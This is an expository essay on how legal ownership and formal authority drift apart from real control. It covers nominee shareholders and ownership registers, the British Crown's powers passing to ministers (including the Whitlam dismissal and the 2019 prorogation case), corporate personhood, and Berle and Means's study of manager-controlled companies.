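Beneficial owners can lose legal rights when the registered owner of their shares changes. When Michael Dell bought out his computer company in 2013, shareholders who thought the price too low could ask a Delaware court to set a fair one, provided that the registered owner had held the shares continuously until the deal closed. The custodian banks of several funds had moved the funds' shares out of Cede's name and into those of their own nominees. The funds remained the beneficial owners throughout, but in 2015 the judge held that they had lost their claim because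 the registered owner had changed. He said that the law ought to treat the banks behind Cede as the registered owners, but that precedent prevented him from doing so. Delaware amended its statute in 2022 to let beneficial owners make the demand themselves.

T. Rowe Price, another investor in the same deal, lost its claim to a court-set price because the chain worked as designed. It opposed the buyout, but its own computer system sent an instruction to vote in favour, and every intermediary passed the instruction on. Only shares that had not been voted for the buyout qualified for a court-set price. T. Rowe Price paid its clients about $194 million in compensation.

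DTC plans to let brokers record their entitlements as tokens on a blockchain, and Securities and Exchange Commission staff cleared a three-year trial in December 2025. Cede would remain the registered owner.

### Nominees who hide the person in control

Stock market participants know that Cede owns nothing for itself, but a private company's register can mislead because the name on it may look like that of an ordinary owner. Suppose a man who owes money to his former wife wants to run a business that she cannot find. He pays a company-formation agent to supply a *nominee shareholder*, who appears on the register and privately signs a declaration that she holds the shares in trust for him. In English law, the Companies Act 2006 helps keep the arrangement secret by forbidding a company to enter notice of any trust on its register of shareholders. The rule spares companies from investigating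 their shareholders' private arrangements, but it also means that the register does not show who can direct the nominee.

The agent may also supply a *nominee director*. A nominee shareholder is a bare trustee and should follow the owner's instructions, but a director owes duties to the company and must exercise independent judgment. A director who signs whatever arrives is breaching those duties. British law also applies many directors' duties to a *shadow director*, a person whose instructions the directors usually follow, but these are hard to enforce against someone whose name appears nowhere. In 2012 the *Guardian* and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists identified 28 nominee directors who together fronted more than 21,500 companies. The agents did not expect these directors to supervise the companies, and with so many they could not have done so.

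Governments have responded with registers of the people behind companies, but the idea is centuries old. Hannay describes a bill of about 1529 that would have made every use void unless it was enrolled in the Court of Common Pleas. Under a later draft, officers in each county would have recorded uses within forty days on a roll open to interested parties. Hannay thinks this scheme probably failed because it was too difficult to administer.

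Since 2016, British companies have had to report anyone who holds more than 25% of their shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of the board, or otherwise has significant influence or control. The law treats a nominee's shares as belonging to the person she holds them for, so someone who meets one of these tests through a nominee must still be reported. For years, though, Companies House, which runs the register, published what companies sent it without checking the identities of the people named. Since November 2025, new directors and newly reported controllers have had to prove their identity, and existing ones have been doing so in stages. These checks confirm that a named person exists, but not that he actually controls the company.

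In the European Union, registers of beneficial owners were open to everyone until November 2022, when the Court of Justice ruled that general public access intruded too far into owners' private lives. A 2024 directive restored access for people with a legitimate interest, including journalists and anti-corruption campaigners, and gave member states until July 2026 to put those provisions into law.

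In the United States, the Corporate Transparency Act, passed in 2021, required most small companies to tell FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime office, who controlled them or owned at least 25%. The police, other agencies and, with the company's consent, its bank could see the reports, but the public could not. The Act excluded nominees from its definition of a beneficial owner, so a company could not comply by naming one. Reporting began in January 2024, and FinCEN expected some 32 million existing companies to file.

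Lawsuits interrupted the scheme almost at once, and in March 2025 FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in an American state still have to report, and even they need not name owners who are American. The Treasury cited the burden on small businesses. The rule matters to proposals to make AI-run companies disclose their owners, since a company formed in Delaware no longer has to report its owners to FinCEN. In December 2025 a federal appeals court held that the Act was constitutional, but the ruling did not restore reporting for American companies. Congress had given the Treasury power to grant exemptions, so a later administration could withdraw this one without a new statute.

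## How the British Crown's powers passed to ministers

Only convention obliges the King to approve the bills that Parliament passes, whereas a court can order a trustee to follow the beneficial owner's instructions. Even so, no monarch has refused a bill since 1708. The law also lets the King choose ministers, end parliaments, make treaties and go to war, but by convention ministers make nearly all of these decisions.

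Most of these powers belong to the *royal prerogative*, the Crown's legal powers that do not come from an Act of Parliament. The Victorian lawyer A. V. Dicey defined it as the "residue" of the Crown's old discretionary authority, as quoted in Torrance's (2023) parliamentary briefing, *The royal prerogative and ministerial advice*. Parliament can reduce this residue by statute at any time. The judge Edward Coke ruled in 1610 that no monarch can add to it.

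### What the King signs and who decides

| Power | What the King does | Who decides in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Assent to bills | Signs a commission telling peers to announce his assent | The two Houses of Parliament |
| Appointing a prime minister | Receives the new prime minister in private | Voters and MPs, or the governing party between elections |
| Appointing other ministers | Approves a list | The prime minister |
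| Summoning and dissolving Parliament | Signs a proclamation | The prime minister |
| Proroguing Parliament (ending a session without an election) | Approves an order at the Privy Council | The prime minister |
| War | Usually nothing | The prime minister and Cabinet |
| Treaties | Signs documents that let ministers sign treaties | The Foreign Secretary and Cabinet |

Ministers tell the King what to do by giving him "advice". The political historian Vernon Bogdanor, whom Torrance quotes, calls the word a euphemism, because the monarch normally has no option but to accept. When Theresa May became prime minister in July 2016, she sent Elizabeth II a list of ministers that she had "the honour to recommend", and the Queen marked it "Approved" and initialled it. The Lord Chancellor's request for assent to a bill still contains the words "if you shall so please".

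Nobody formally advises the King on whom to make prime minister. After an election he appoints the person most likely to have the support of the House of Commons. Elizabeth II last used her own judgment in 1963, when Harold Macmillan fell ill and she chose the Earl of Home after wide consultation in the Conservative Party. The parties now elect their leaders. In 2022 Conservative members chose Liz Truss, and the Queen appointed her the next day. The UK Constitutional Law Association reports that in May 2025 the Court of Appeal held that the party had not exercised a "public function" in running that vote. The monarch's choice had passed to the members of a body that the law treats as private for this purpose.

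The conventions on war are less settled. In 2003 the Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, told the House of Lords that the decision to use force did not legally need Parliament's approval. Tony Blair still held a vote before invading Iraq, and David Cameron gave up a plan to bomb Syria in 2013 because MPs voted against it. Many people then thought a new convention had formed, but in 2018 Theresa May bombed Syria without asking MPs first. Since 2010 the Commons has had a statutory power to delay the ratification of treaties, but not to veto it.

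### How monarchs lost the choice

The Bill of Rights of 1689 stopped the monarch from suspending laws or raising taxes without Parliament's consent. Monarchs still chose their own ministers and largely ran foreign policy, but they needed ministers who could persuade the Commons to vote money.

In 1708 Queen Anne refused assent to a bill to organise a militia in Scotland. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 4 Extra questions* points out that the government had advised her to do so. A French fleet was on its way to Scotland with the exiled claimant to the throne, and ministers did not want to arm men who might join him. Although people often cite the refusal as the last time a monarch overrode Parliament, Anne was acting on her ministers' advice, as the later convention requires.

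The convention does not settle that case, since monarchs are supposed to follow both their ministers and the two Houses. Ministers and Parliament rarely conflict over a bill, because a government usually has a majority in the Commons. Late in 2019, when MPs were blocking the government's plans for leaving the European Union, some people suggested that the prime minister could advise the Queen to refuse assent to any bill passed against his wishes. He never did, so nobody knows which rule would have prevailed.

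According to Torrance, George I stopped attending Cabinet after 1714, largely because his English was poor. Other historians date this a few years later and note that he could talk to his ministers in French. Whatever the reason, ministers began to settle policy without him and to present a single view, so the king could no longer side with those who agreed with him.

Ministers could also put pressure on the monarch by threatening to resign. George IV wanted to spare a County Clare man sentenced to death for burning down his own house. Robert Peel, the Home Secretary, said he would resign if the king insisted, and the king gave way. As the constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings put it, a king could reject his ministers' advice only if he could find others able to keep a majority in the Commons. The Reform Acts of 1832 made this harder because governments came to depend more on voters and less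 on royal favour.

William IV tried to take back the power to choose his ministers in November 1834. The Whig prime minister, Lord Melbourne, had lost his leader in the Commons, who had inherited a peerage and moved to the Lords. The king disliked the proposed replacement, Lord John Russell, and removed the whole ministry, though it still had a majority. He made Sir Robert Peel prime minister and dissolved Parliament. Peel's Conservatives gained about a hundred seats in the election but fell short of a majority. After repeated defeats in the Commons, Peel resigned in April 1835, and the king had to take Melbourne back.

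Nobody doubted that William had the legal power to dismiss his ministers, but using it left him for five months with a government that could not pass its bills. No British monarch has dismissed a ministry since. Some historians, including Jennings, date the last dismissal to 1783, perhaps because Melbourne had invited the king to seek other advisers if he wished.

In 1913 George V considered refusing assent to the bill to give Ireland its own parliament. His prime minister, H. H. Asquith, wrote to him in a memorandum that the king had an undoubted power to change his advisers, but that William IV's use of it had damaged the Crown's authority. Ministers would listen to the king's objections, Asquith wrote, but "the ultimate decision rests with them", because they answered to Parliament and the king did not. The bill received assent in 1914. The rule that the monarch acts on advice thus developed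 over two centuries as monarchs gave way, without ever being enacted.

### Bagehot and Dicey on why it worked

In *The English Constitution* (1867), Walter Bagehot, editor of *The Economist*, divided the institutions of government into "dignified" parts, which win the people's loyalty, and "efficient" parts, which do the work. He considered the Queen the chief dignified part and the Cabinet, a committee of politicians whom the Commons could remove, the chief efficient part. He wrote that she kept "the right to be consulted, the right to encourage, the right to warn".

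Bagehot thought that most of the public did not know that ministers exercised the Crown's powers, and that this ignorance was useful. The monarchy, he wrote, "enables our real rulers to change without heedless people knowing it". He held that government by committee was safe in England because ordinary people believed the Queen was governing and obeyed for her sake. Fuller later argued nearly the opposite, that a fiction is dangerous only when people believe it.

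Bagehot's evidence was thin. He relied on his own impressions of what shopkeepers and labourers thought, and he had a low opinion of both. He described the constitution as it stood in 1865 and 1866, as he said in the second edition, and he knew little of what went on inside the palace. Victoria's letters, published in the twentieth century, show that she interfered with appointments and foreign policy a good deal more than his account suggests.

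Dicey's *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution* (1885) described the same arrangement in plainer terms. Dicey argued that most constitutional conventions governed the use of the Crown's discretionary powers, and that they existed to ensure ministers used those powers as the Commons, and ultimately the voters, wished.

Dicey argued that politicians obey conventions, which no judge will enforce, because anyone who broke one would soon have to break the law as well. If ministers failed to summon Parliament for more than a year, the annual Act that authorised army discipline would lapse, and so would some taxes. Officers and tax collectors would then be acting illegally, and courts would find against them.

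The argument works for that example but not for many others. Jennings objected that a monarch who refused assent would break no law, either at the time or later. The events of 1834 suggest a better explanation, that monarchs follow the convention because they would lose more than they gained by breaking it. Bogdanor says that a monarch who rejects formal advice makes an enemy of one of the main parties, and that no constitutional sovereign can last long once people see him as partisan.

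### What ministers gain from the royal form

Ministers took over these powers from the king unchanged. If Parliament had created them by statute, it would have had to define each one and could have attached limits. Glanville Ram, the government's senior legislative drafter, wrote in a 1945 memorandum that a minister may use any power that the Crown has unless a statute prevents it.

Gladstone's government used the Crown's powers in 1871 to stop officers from buying their ranks in the army, after the Lords held up a bill to end the practice. The practice rested on a royal warrant, so ministers advised Victoria to cancel the warrant, and she did. The Lords then passed the bill, partly because it provided the officers' compensation. Bagehot remarked that this was minor compared with what the Queen, by which he meant her ministers, could legally do without Parliament. She could sell the navy's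 ships, he wrote, or make peace by giving up Cornwall.

Ministers still use the Crown's prerogative powers. Two days after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, an *Order in Council* (an order that the monarch approves at a meeting of the Privy Council) let ministers requisition British ships, including the liner *Queen Elizabeth 2*. Nobody in Britain has a statutory right to a passport, and the Home Secretary can withdraw one under the prerogative.

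In 1965 an Order in Council separated the Chagos Islands, in the Indian Ocean, from the colony of Mauritius. Between 1968 and 1973 the British authorities removed the whole population so that the United States could have a military base on Diego Garcia. In 2004 ministers used another Order in Council, which Parliament had not debated, to bar the islanders from returning. The islanders challenged the order and lost in the House of Lords in 2008, by three judges to two.

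Ministers do not know exactly which powers they have inherited from the Crown. In 2003 the government told Parliament that it kept no list of prerogative powers and that compiling one would not be feasible. A few years later it surveyed 64 departments and agencies, but it did not claim that its report was complete.

The royal connection also protects some decisions from scrutiny. Erskine May's *Royal prerogative*, part of the standard guide to parliamentary procedure, lists subjects, including honours and church appointments, on which MPs may not question the prime minister about his advice to the monarch. Since 2010, communications with the monarch have had an absolute exemption, lasting at least 20 years, from freedom of information requests.

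The monarch benefits too, since ministers take the blame for what he does on their advice. Some prerogative powers are hard to define in advance without making them useless in an emergency. Parliament has replaced others with statutes, including powers over the intelligence services and the civil service, so the rest survive partly because MPs have not got round to replacing them or have not wanted to.

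### The dismissal of Gough Whitlam

In Australia a governor-general exercises the monarch's powers. Under the constitution of 1901 he can dismiss ministers at will, but by convention he follows their advice. In practice the prime minister also chooses him. George V reluctantly accepted this in 1930, when Prime Minister James Scullin pressed him to appoint Isaac Isaacs. In 1974 Whitlam, the Labor prime minister, picked the judge John Kerr for the post.

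Whitlam had a majority in the House of Representatives, but the opposition controlled the Senate. In October 1975 the Senate put off voting on the bills that funded the government. Malcolm Fraser, the opposition leader, said his side would pass them if Whitlam called a general election. Whitlam replied that a government answers to the lower house, and waited for the senators to give way. The money would run out around the end of November.

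On 11 November Whitlam went to see Kerr to ask for a half-Senate election. Kerr handed him a letter of dismissal, then appointed Fraser, who promised to get the money bills through and to advise an election for both houses. The Senate passed the bills that afternoon. The House voted no confidence in Fraser and asked Kerr to bring Whitlam back, but Kerr would not see the Speaker until he had dissolved Parliament. The Speaker appealed to the Queen, and the Palace answered that the matter was for the governor-general.

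Kerr reasoned that a prime minister who cannot obtain money from Parliament must resign or call a general election, and that the governor-general has a duty to remove one who does neither. The chief justice, Garfield Barwick, had given him the same view in a written opinion. The argument has some force in Australia because the Senate can legally block money bills, which the British House of Lords has not been able to do since 1911, so an Australian government arguably needs the support of both houses to survive.

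Whitlam's defenders said that governments in this tradition depend on the lower house alone, and that Kerr had replaced a man who had its confidence with one who lost a vote there within hours. They also said Kerr acted too early, since the government's money had not run out and a few opposition senators might have changed their minds.

The strongest objection is that Kerr never told Whitlam he was considering dismissal, so Whitlam could not choose an election instead. Kerr later explained that he feared Whitlam would have him removed first. Kerr could dismiss Whitlam by handing him a letter, whereas Whitlam had to advise the Queen in London to remove Kerr, which was slower. Kerr did not tell the Queen either. In a letter to her private secretary, which the National Archives of Australia released in 2020, he wrote that he thought it better for her not to know in advance. Kerr dismissed Whitlam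 without first using the lesser power to warn, which Bagehot had listed among the monarch's rights.

Fraser won the December election by a very large margin. Kerr's defenders often cite this, and it explains why the dismissal lasted when William IV's did not. It does not settle whether Kerr was entitled to act, because the voters were choosing a government rather than judging his conduct. No governor-general has dismissed a prime minister since, and the clause Kerr relied on remains in the constitution.

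### Who may end a parliament

Until 2011 the British monarch dissolved Parliament when the prime minister asked, within a five-year limit, and prime ministers chose dates that suited them. The Liberal Democrats, who entered a coalition with the Conservatives in 2010, did not want their larger partner to have that advantage. The *Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011* therefore replaced this prerogative power with scheduled elections every five years in May. An earlier election required the votes of two-thirds of all MPs, or a vote of no confidence after which no government won the confidence of the Commons within 14 days.

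In 2017 MPs approved Theresa May's request for an early election by 522 votes to 13, more than the two-thirds majority required. Boris Johnson asked for one three times in the autumn of 2019 and fell short of two-thirds each time. He then got an election through a separate Act, which needed only a simple majority, so the two-thirds rule was never much of an obstacle to a majority willing to legislate.

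The 2011 Act did not change the power to prorogue Parliament. While Parliament is prorogued, neither House can meet, debate or pass laws. In late August 2019 Johnson advised the Queen to prorogue Parliament, and she approved the order at a Privy Council meeting. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Supreme Court rules unanimously that the prorogation of Parliament was unlawful* (2019) dates the prorogation from 9 September to 14 October, a period of five weeks. Britain was due to leave the European Union on 31 October, and many MPs wanted to stop it from leaving without an agreement. The government said it needed time to prepare a new legislative programme.

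The campaigner Gina Miller challenged the advice in England, and a group of parliamentarians led by Joanna Cherry did so in Scotland. The English judges held that the decision was political and that the law offered no standard for judging it. The Scottish appeal judges held that Johnson had acted for the improper purpose of escaping scrutiny. On appeal, in *Miller (No 2)*, eleven justices of the UK Supreme Court (2019), the most that may sit, held unanimously that the prorogation was unlawful.

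The justices asked how far the power to prorogue extended and did not rule on Johnson's motive. Every prerogative power has limits, and courts ordinarily decide what they are. The justices based the limit on prorogation on the principles that Parliament can make any law and that ministers answer to it. A prime minister who could prorogue Parliament for as long as he liked could defeat both. A prorogation that prevents Parliament from doing its work is therefore unlawful unless there is a reasonable justification. The usual preparations for a new session take under a week, and the government gave no reason for needing five weeks. The court found that nothing before it justified "such an extreme effect" (Dearden, 2019, *Supreme Court decision*).

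The court reviewed the prime minister's advice, not the Queen's decision. Everyone in the case assumed that convention had obliged her to accept the advice, and the justices expressed no view on whether it had. Torrance thinks it unclear how far the monarch must follow advice on prorogation. Because the advice was unlawful, the order based on it and the prorogation ceremony in the House of Lords were both void. Lady Hale, the court's president, said it was as if the royal commissioners had walked in with a blank sheet of paper. MPs returned the next day. The ceremony had also announced the Queen's assent to a bill on repairing the Houses of Parliament, so officials had to obtain her assent again.

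Bloomfield, in *Supreme Court rules against the prime minister*, writes that nobody had predicted the scale of the defeat. The legal philosopher John Finnis argued that the court had turned a political principle into a legal rule. He thought the court claimed to be finding the limits of the power when it was really judging how well Johnson had used it. MPs also had their own remedies, since they could have voted the government out and, in the week before the prorogation, had passed an Act requiring Johnson to seek a delay to Britain's departure.

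According to the headnote to *Cherry v Advocate General for Scotland* (2019) in the Scottish Law Reports, the court answered that ministers are not accountable to Parliament while it is prorogued, so accountability to Parliament cannot be a reason for judges not to intervene. That argument is hard to reject when a prorogation has no end in sight. It is less convincing for a five-week prorogation that MPs had expected, although those weeks made up more than half of the time left before 31 October.

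Parliament gave up its control over early elections in the *Dissolution and Calling of Parliament Act 2022*. The Act repealed the Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011, but government lawyers had doubted whether repeal alone would bring back a prerogative that a statute had replaced. Section 2 therefore makes the old powers exercisable again as if the 2011 Act "had never been enacted". The House of Lords wanted to make an early dissolution depend on a vote of the Commons. MPs rejected this, so the monarch again formally holds the power to dissolve Parliament, but in practice the prime minister decides when to use it.

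Section 3 bars courts from questioning the use, or even the "purported" use, of these powers. Its drafters evidently had *Miller (No 2)* in mind. The section covers dissolving and calling parliaments but not proroguing them, so the Supreme Court's ruling still applies to a prime minister who wants to suspend Parliament without an election.

The monarch may still be able to refuse a prime minister's request to dissolve Parliament. In 1950 George VI's private secretary, Alan Lascelles, wrote to *The Times* under the name "Senex" that a wise sovereign would refuse only if Parliament could still do its job, an election would harm the economy, and another prime minister could govern with a working majority. While the Dissolution and Calling of Parliament Act 2022 was going through Parliament, the government agreed that a refusal remained possible in exceptional circumstances.

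In July 2022 many of Johnson's ministers were resigning, and some people feared that he would ask the Queen for an election to save himself. According to the *Financial Times*, officials planned to tell Downing Street that she "couldn't come to the phone", so that she would not have to refuse. Johnson resigned without asking. Rishi Sunak was the first prime minister to use the revived power. Charles III granted his request in May 2024, seven months before Parliament would have ended automatically.

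## The company as a legal person, with owners who do not run it

English lawyers treat the Crown as a legal person distinct from the monarch, so it survives the monarch's death. A company is also a legal person, so it carries on when its shareholders die or sell their shares.

In 1931 Henry Ford and his family held every share in the Ford Motor Company. The economist Gardiner Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, remarked that Ford might point to the factories he "owned" but legally owned none of them. They belonged to the company. An unpaid supplier had to sue the company and, under *limited liability*, could not take Ford's house. As the only shareholders, the Fords still chose the directors and received the profits. In most very large companies today, shareholders receive the profits but have little say in running the business.

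### What a company is, and whether it matters

Lawyers have long disagreed about what this "person" is. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) outlines the main theories. One treats a company as a creation of the state, formed by statute or charter. Another treats it as a group of people who have agreed to act together, with its name as shorthand for their agreements with one another. A third treats it as a real entity whose interests can differ from those of its members.

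The philosopher John Dewey argued in *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality* (1926) that no theory of corporate personality decides a case, because lawyers have used each theory for opposite ends. Pope Innocent IV called a cathedral chapter a fictitious person with no body or will of its own, so the Church could not excommunicate the chapter but could still excommunicate every member. Modern companies used the same idea to escape blame. If a company has no soul, it cannot be guilty of a moral wrong, and a court cannot easily pursue thousands of changing shareholders instead.

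Trade unions faced the same problem. Treating a union as a real person made it easier for an employer to sue it and take its funds, while treating it as a collection of separate workers protected the funds but made it harder for the workers to bargain together.

Dewey thought that "person" in law should mean only something with legal rights and duties, and that courts should ask which rights and duties a body ought to have. He imagined married women forming a corporation at a time when the common law did not let a wife make contracts. Even someone who thought a corporation was nothing more than its members would probably accept that this corporation could make contracts.

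One objection to this view is that it would allow a tree to be a person. Dewey replied that rights and duties change how people and companies act, whereas a tree behaves the same whether or not it has rights. His argument does not determine which rights a judge should grant, but it shows why the word "person" cannot settle the question.

### Salomon and his creditors

Aron Salomon had made boots in Whitechapel, in east London, for more than thirty years. Four of his sons worked for him and kept asking for a share of the business. In July 1892 he formed a company to buy it. The Companies Act 1862 required seven members, so Salomon, his wife, a daughter and the four sons took one £1 share each.

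The company agreed to pay Salomon more than £39,000. One judge in the later court case called this price extravagant, though he thought Salomon could have sold the business to someone else and kept at least £10,000 after paying its debts. As money came in, the company paid him, and he used £20,000 of it to buy 20,000 more shares. He took another £10,000 in *debentures*, which were promises of repayment secured on the company's assets, and about £1,000 in cash. The rest paid off the old firm's debts. Salomon now held 20,001 of the 20,007 shares and managed the company. He was also a creditor whose claim ranked ahead of those of its ordinary suppliers.

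Then strikes and a slump hit the boot trade. Edmund Broderip lent Salomon £5,000 on the security of the debentures, and Salomon lent the money to the company. When the company missed an interest payment, Broderip enforced his security, and the company went into liquidation. Its assets covered Broderip's loan and left about £1,055, which Salomon claimed under the debentures. The unsecured creditors were owed £7,733 and would get nothing.

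The trial judge thought that the company was only Salomon under another name and had acted as his agent, so Salomon had to cover its debts. The Court of Appeal also made him liable, but regarded the company as his trustee. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously reversed both rulings in *Salomon v. Salomon & Co Ltd* (decided in November 1896 and reported in 1897). Lord Halsbury said that if the company existed, the business belonged to it and not to Salomon, and if it did not exist, there was nobody to be his agent.

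The Court of Appeal had described Salomon's relatives as mere puppets. Lord Herschell was willing to assume that they held their shares in trust for Salomon, but thought this made no difference, because the Act required only that seven people hold shares, no matter for whom.

The creditors had dealt with "A. Salomon & Co." and then with "Aron Salomon and Company, Limited", which the same man ran. Lord Macnaghten supposed that they trusted the company because Salomon had always paid his debts, but said they had "only themselves to blame", since the change was on record. The registers showed who held the shares and debentures, though few tradesmen checked them before supplying leather. Salomon had at least paid the old firm's creditors in full, and he was poor by the time he reached the House of Lords.

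In the same speech, Macnaghten called it a "great scandal" that debenture holders usually took everything when a company failed. Parliament soon gave employees' wages priority over debentures like Salomon's, and since 2003 English law has reserved part of the money from such security for unsecured creditors. A modern English company needs only one shareholder, so Salomon would no longer need his six relatives to form one.

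### When courts look behind the company

Courts sometimes disregard a company's separate legal personality, which lawyers call "piercing the corporate veil". Chesterman gives fraud and injustice as the grounds. English judges have kept the exception narrow. In *Jones v Lipman* (1962), a man agreed to sell his house, changed his mind and transferred it to a company he controlled to keep it from the buyer. The judge ordered both him and the company to complete the sale.

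In 2013 the UK Supreme Court said courts could pierce the corporate veil only when someone uses a company to evade a duty they already have, or to stop someone enforcing it. The case, *Prest v Petrodel*, concerned a divorced oil trader whose companies owned several houses. The court refused to pierce the veil because he had not put the houses in the companies to escape any duty to his wife. But it found that the companies held the houses in trust for him, so without disregarding the companies, it could order them to transfer the houses to her.

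American courts are more willing to pierce the veil, especially where an owner has mixed the company's money with his own or left it too little to pay its debts. Robert Thompson, a law professor who studied some 1,600 reported American cases in 1991, found that courts had pierced the veil in about 40% of them. In his sample, they never did so for a company with publicly traded shares.

### How American companies gained constitutional rights

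Constitutional lawsuits also tested the theories of the company. A royal charter of 1769 put trustees in charge of Dartmouth College. In 1816 the New Hampshire legislature added trustees and a board of overseers, and the old trustees sued.

In 1819 the US Supreme Court decided for the trustees of Dartmouth College. Chief Justice John Marshall described a corporation as "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". He also held that the college's charter was a contract, and the Constitution forbids states to impair contracts. The legislature therefore could not remake the college, even though the law had created it. States responded by reserving a right to amend the charters they granted.

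*Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886) was a tax case. California let most owners, but not railways, subtract their mortgages from the taxable value of their property. The company relied on the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to deny any "person" the equal protection of the laws. The amendment was ratified in 1868, chiefly to protect freed slaves.

The Supreme Court decided for the railway because state officials had included the fences beside the track in their valuation, which they had no power to do. The judges therefore did not need to consider the Amendment. The claim that a corporation is a "person" under the Amendment appears in the *headnote*, a summary that the court's reporter, Bancroft Davis, printed above the opinion. Davis also recorded that Chief Justice Morrison Waite said before the argument began that the judges all thought the Amendment applied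 to corporations. When Davis asked whether to print the remark, Waite left it to him, because the court had "avoided meeting the constitutional question".

A headnote has no legal force, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1906. In *Constitutional Fictions*, the legal scholar Aviam Soifer (1992) treats the statement as *dicta*, remarks that a court did not need for its decision, and says that the idea has since "spread like kudzu". The statement may not even qualify as dicta, since it is not in the opinion. But the present law does not depend on it, because in 1888 the court said in an opinion that the Amendment covers private corporations, and explained that they are associations of individuals. Marshall had called a corporation an artificial being, but the court could protect it under either theory.

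Lamoreaux and Novak stress that American corporations never received all the rights of human beings. For example, a company cannot withhold documents on the ground that they would incriminate it. But corporations' rights have grown. *Corporate Person-hood and Constitutional Rights for Corporations* cites the rulings in *Citizens United* (2010), which allowed companies to spend money on election advertisements, and *Hobby Lobby* (2014), which excused a chain of craft shops from providing insurance for some contraceptives.

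In both cases the judges relied heavily on the rights of the people behind the company. This reasoning fits Hobby Lobby, which belonged to one family with shared religious beliefs. It is less convincing for a listed company, whose shareholders may disagree about politics and whose directors can usually pay for an advertisement without asking them.

### How managers came to control large companies

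Means and the lawyer Adolf Berle argued in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932) that in many large American companies no shareholder owned enough to control the managers.

Means's article of the year before uses the Pennsylvania Railroad as an example. At the end of 1929 its largest shareholder, an association of its employees, held 0.34% of the shares, and the twenty largest together held 2.7%. A small shareholder could skip the annual meeting, attend and cast a handful of votes, or sign a *proxy*, which let a committee vote for her. The existing managers chose the committee, so in practice they chose the directors who would supervise them. Means compared this to the Catholic Church, where the pope appoints the cardinals who elect the next pope.

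Berle and Means classified the 200 largest American companies outside finance, ranked by assets, according to who could choose most of the directors.

| Who controlled the company | Number of companies |
|---|---|
| A person or small group owning nearly all the shares | 12 |
| The owner of a majority of the shares | 10 |
| Someone using a legal device, such as a chain of holding companies | 41 |
| The owner of a large minority of the shares | 46½ |
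| The managers | 88½ |
| Nobody, because the company was in receivership | 2 |

The managers controlled about 44% of the companies. A chain of holding companies could give nearly as much control as outright ownership. The Van Sweringen brothers owned just over half of one company, which owned a controlling share of another, and so on. By investing less than $20 million, they controlled eight railways worth more than $2 billion.

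The figures were not fully reliable. Means had reliable information on nearly two-thirds of the companies and relied on newspaper reports and Wall Street gossip for some of the rest. *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* (Cheffins and Bank, 2009) reports that only 21 of the 88½ companies counted as management-controlled met the book's own test, that nobody held 20% of the votes. Berle and Means presumed that managers controlled some of the others, and counted more because their largest shareholder was itself a company under management control.

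Later researchers had better data, because from 1935 listed companies had to report large shareholdings. A congressional committee found that only 61 of the 200 largest companies of 1938 had no dominant shareholder. The economist Robert Gordon objected that the committee had often counted the holdings of several families as those of one group. After excluding subsidiaries and leased railways, he concluded that a small, united group of owners probably controlled less than a third of the remaining 176 companies. By 1963, according to Robert Larner, managers controlled 169 of the 200 largest. Larner counted a 10% holding as enough for an owner to have control, a lower threshold than Berle and Means used, so companies were less likely to count as manager-controlled under his test.

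Cheffins and Bank conclude that ownership and control never separated completely, but that Berle and Means's account is still a sound starting point. Some founders now keep control through shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes at Meta with about an eighth of its shares. Elsewhere, investment funds hold shares bought with the money of many small savers, and the funds' managers usually cast the votes. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated in 2019 that the three largest managers of index funds cast about a quarter of the votes at America's 500 leading listed companies.

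### What shareholders can still do

A beneficial owner can tell a bare trustee what to do, but shareholders usually cannot give orders to directors. In a case the English Court of Appeal decided in 1906, shareholders had voted by a majority of about 55% to sell the company's business, and the directors had refused because they thought the sale unwise. The court sided with the directors because the company's constitution gave them the management of the business and let shareholders override them only by a three-quarters majority.

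Shareholders' main power is to replace the directors. In Britain they can remove a director at any time by a simple majority of the votes cast. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, holders of a majority of the shares can usually do the same. But if directors serve staggered terms, shareholders normally need a reason, such as misconduct. In an ordinary American election with no rival candidate, a director may need only one vote to win, although many large companies have adopted stricter rules.

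Shareholder revolts sometimes succeed. Means describes how shareholders of the Childs restaurant chain threw out its management in 1929, after complaints that it had tried to turn customers into vegetarians. In 2021 Engine No. 1, an investment firm with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, won three of the twelve seats on the oil company's board. It won them because the large fund managers voted for some of its candidates, and someone like Ruth Keller, with her 100 shares, could not have done it alone.

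Berle and Means thought most shareholders' only real power was to sell, according to Dissent's *The Corporation in America*. Selling does not change how the directors run the company, but if enough people sell, the price falls. A buyer can then acquire a majority cheaply and replace the board. Directors often resist with a "poison pill", a plan that lets the other shareholders buy new shares at a discount if one investor's holding grows too large.

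Shareholders can also sue the directors on the company's behalf, and any money they win normally goes to the company. They must usually ask the board to sue first or show that asking would be pointless. Courts seldom second-guess honest business decisions.

Even a tiny holding can be enough to start such a case. Richard Tornetta owned nine shares in the car maker Tesla when he challenged the roughly $56 billion pay package of its chief executive, Elon Musk. A Delaware judge cancelled the package in 2024, and the state's Supreme Court restored it in December 2025. By then Tesla had moved its legal home to Texas, which passed a law in 2025 that lets listed companies require shareholders to hold up to 3% of the shares before bringing such a suit. Tesla adopted the full 3%, a holding worth tens of billions of dollars.

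## How the old forms were abolished, and whether they should have been used at all

Shareholders still hold their titles, but legislators have abolished most of the older forms, long after the power had moved elsewhere. The abolished forms include the empty Quiritary title, the invented trespass and the fiction of a court crier who owed land he did not have.

| Form | When power had moved | What ended the form | What replaced it | Interval |
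|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare Quiritary title | When praetors began protecting buyers, between 67 BC and about AD 100 | Justinian's law of 530 or 531 | A single kind of ownership | 430 to 600 years |
| Bill of Middlesex and quominus | By about 1600 | Uniformity of Process Act 1832 | One writ for all three courts | About 230 years |
| Common recovery | From 1440 | Fines and Recoveries Act 1833 | A registered deed | About 390 years |
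| Old actions for freehold land | By about 1650, when ejectment was doing their work | Real Property Limitation Act 1833 | Ejectment | About 180 years |
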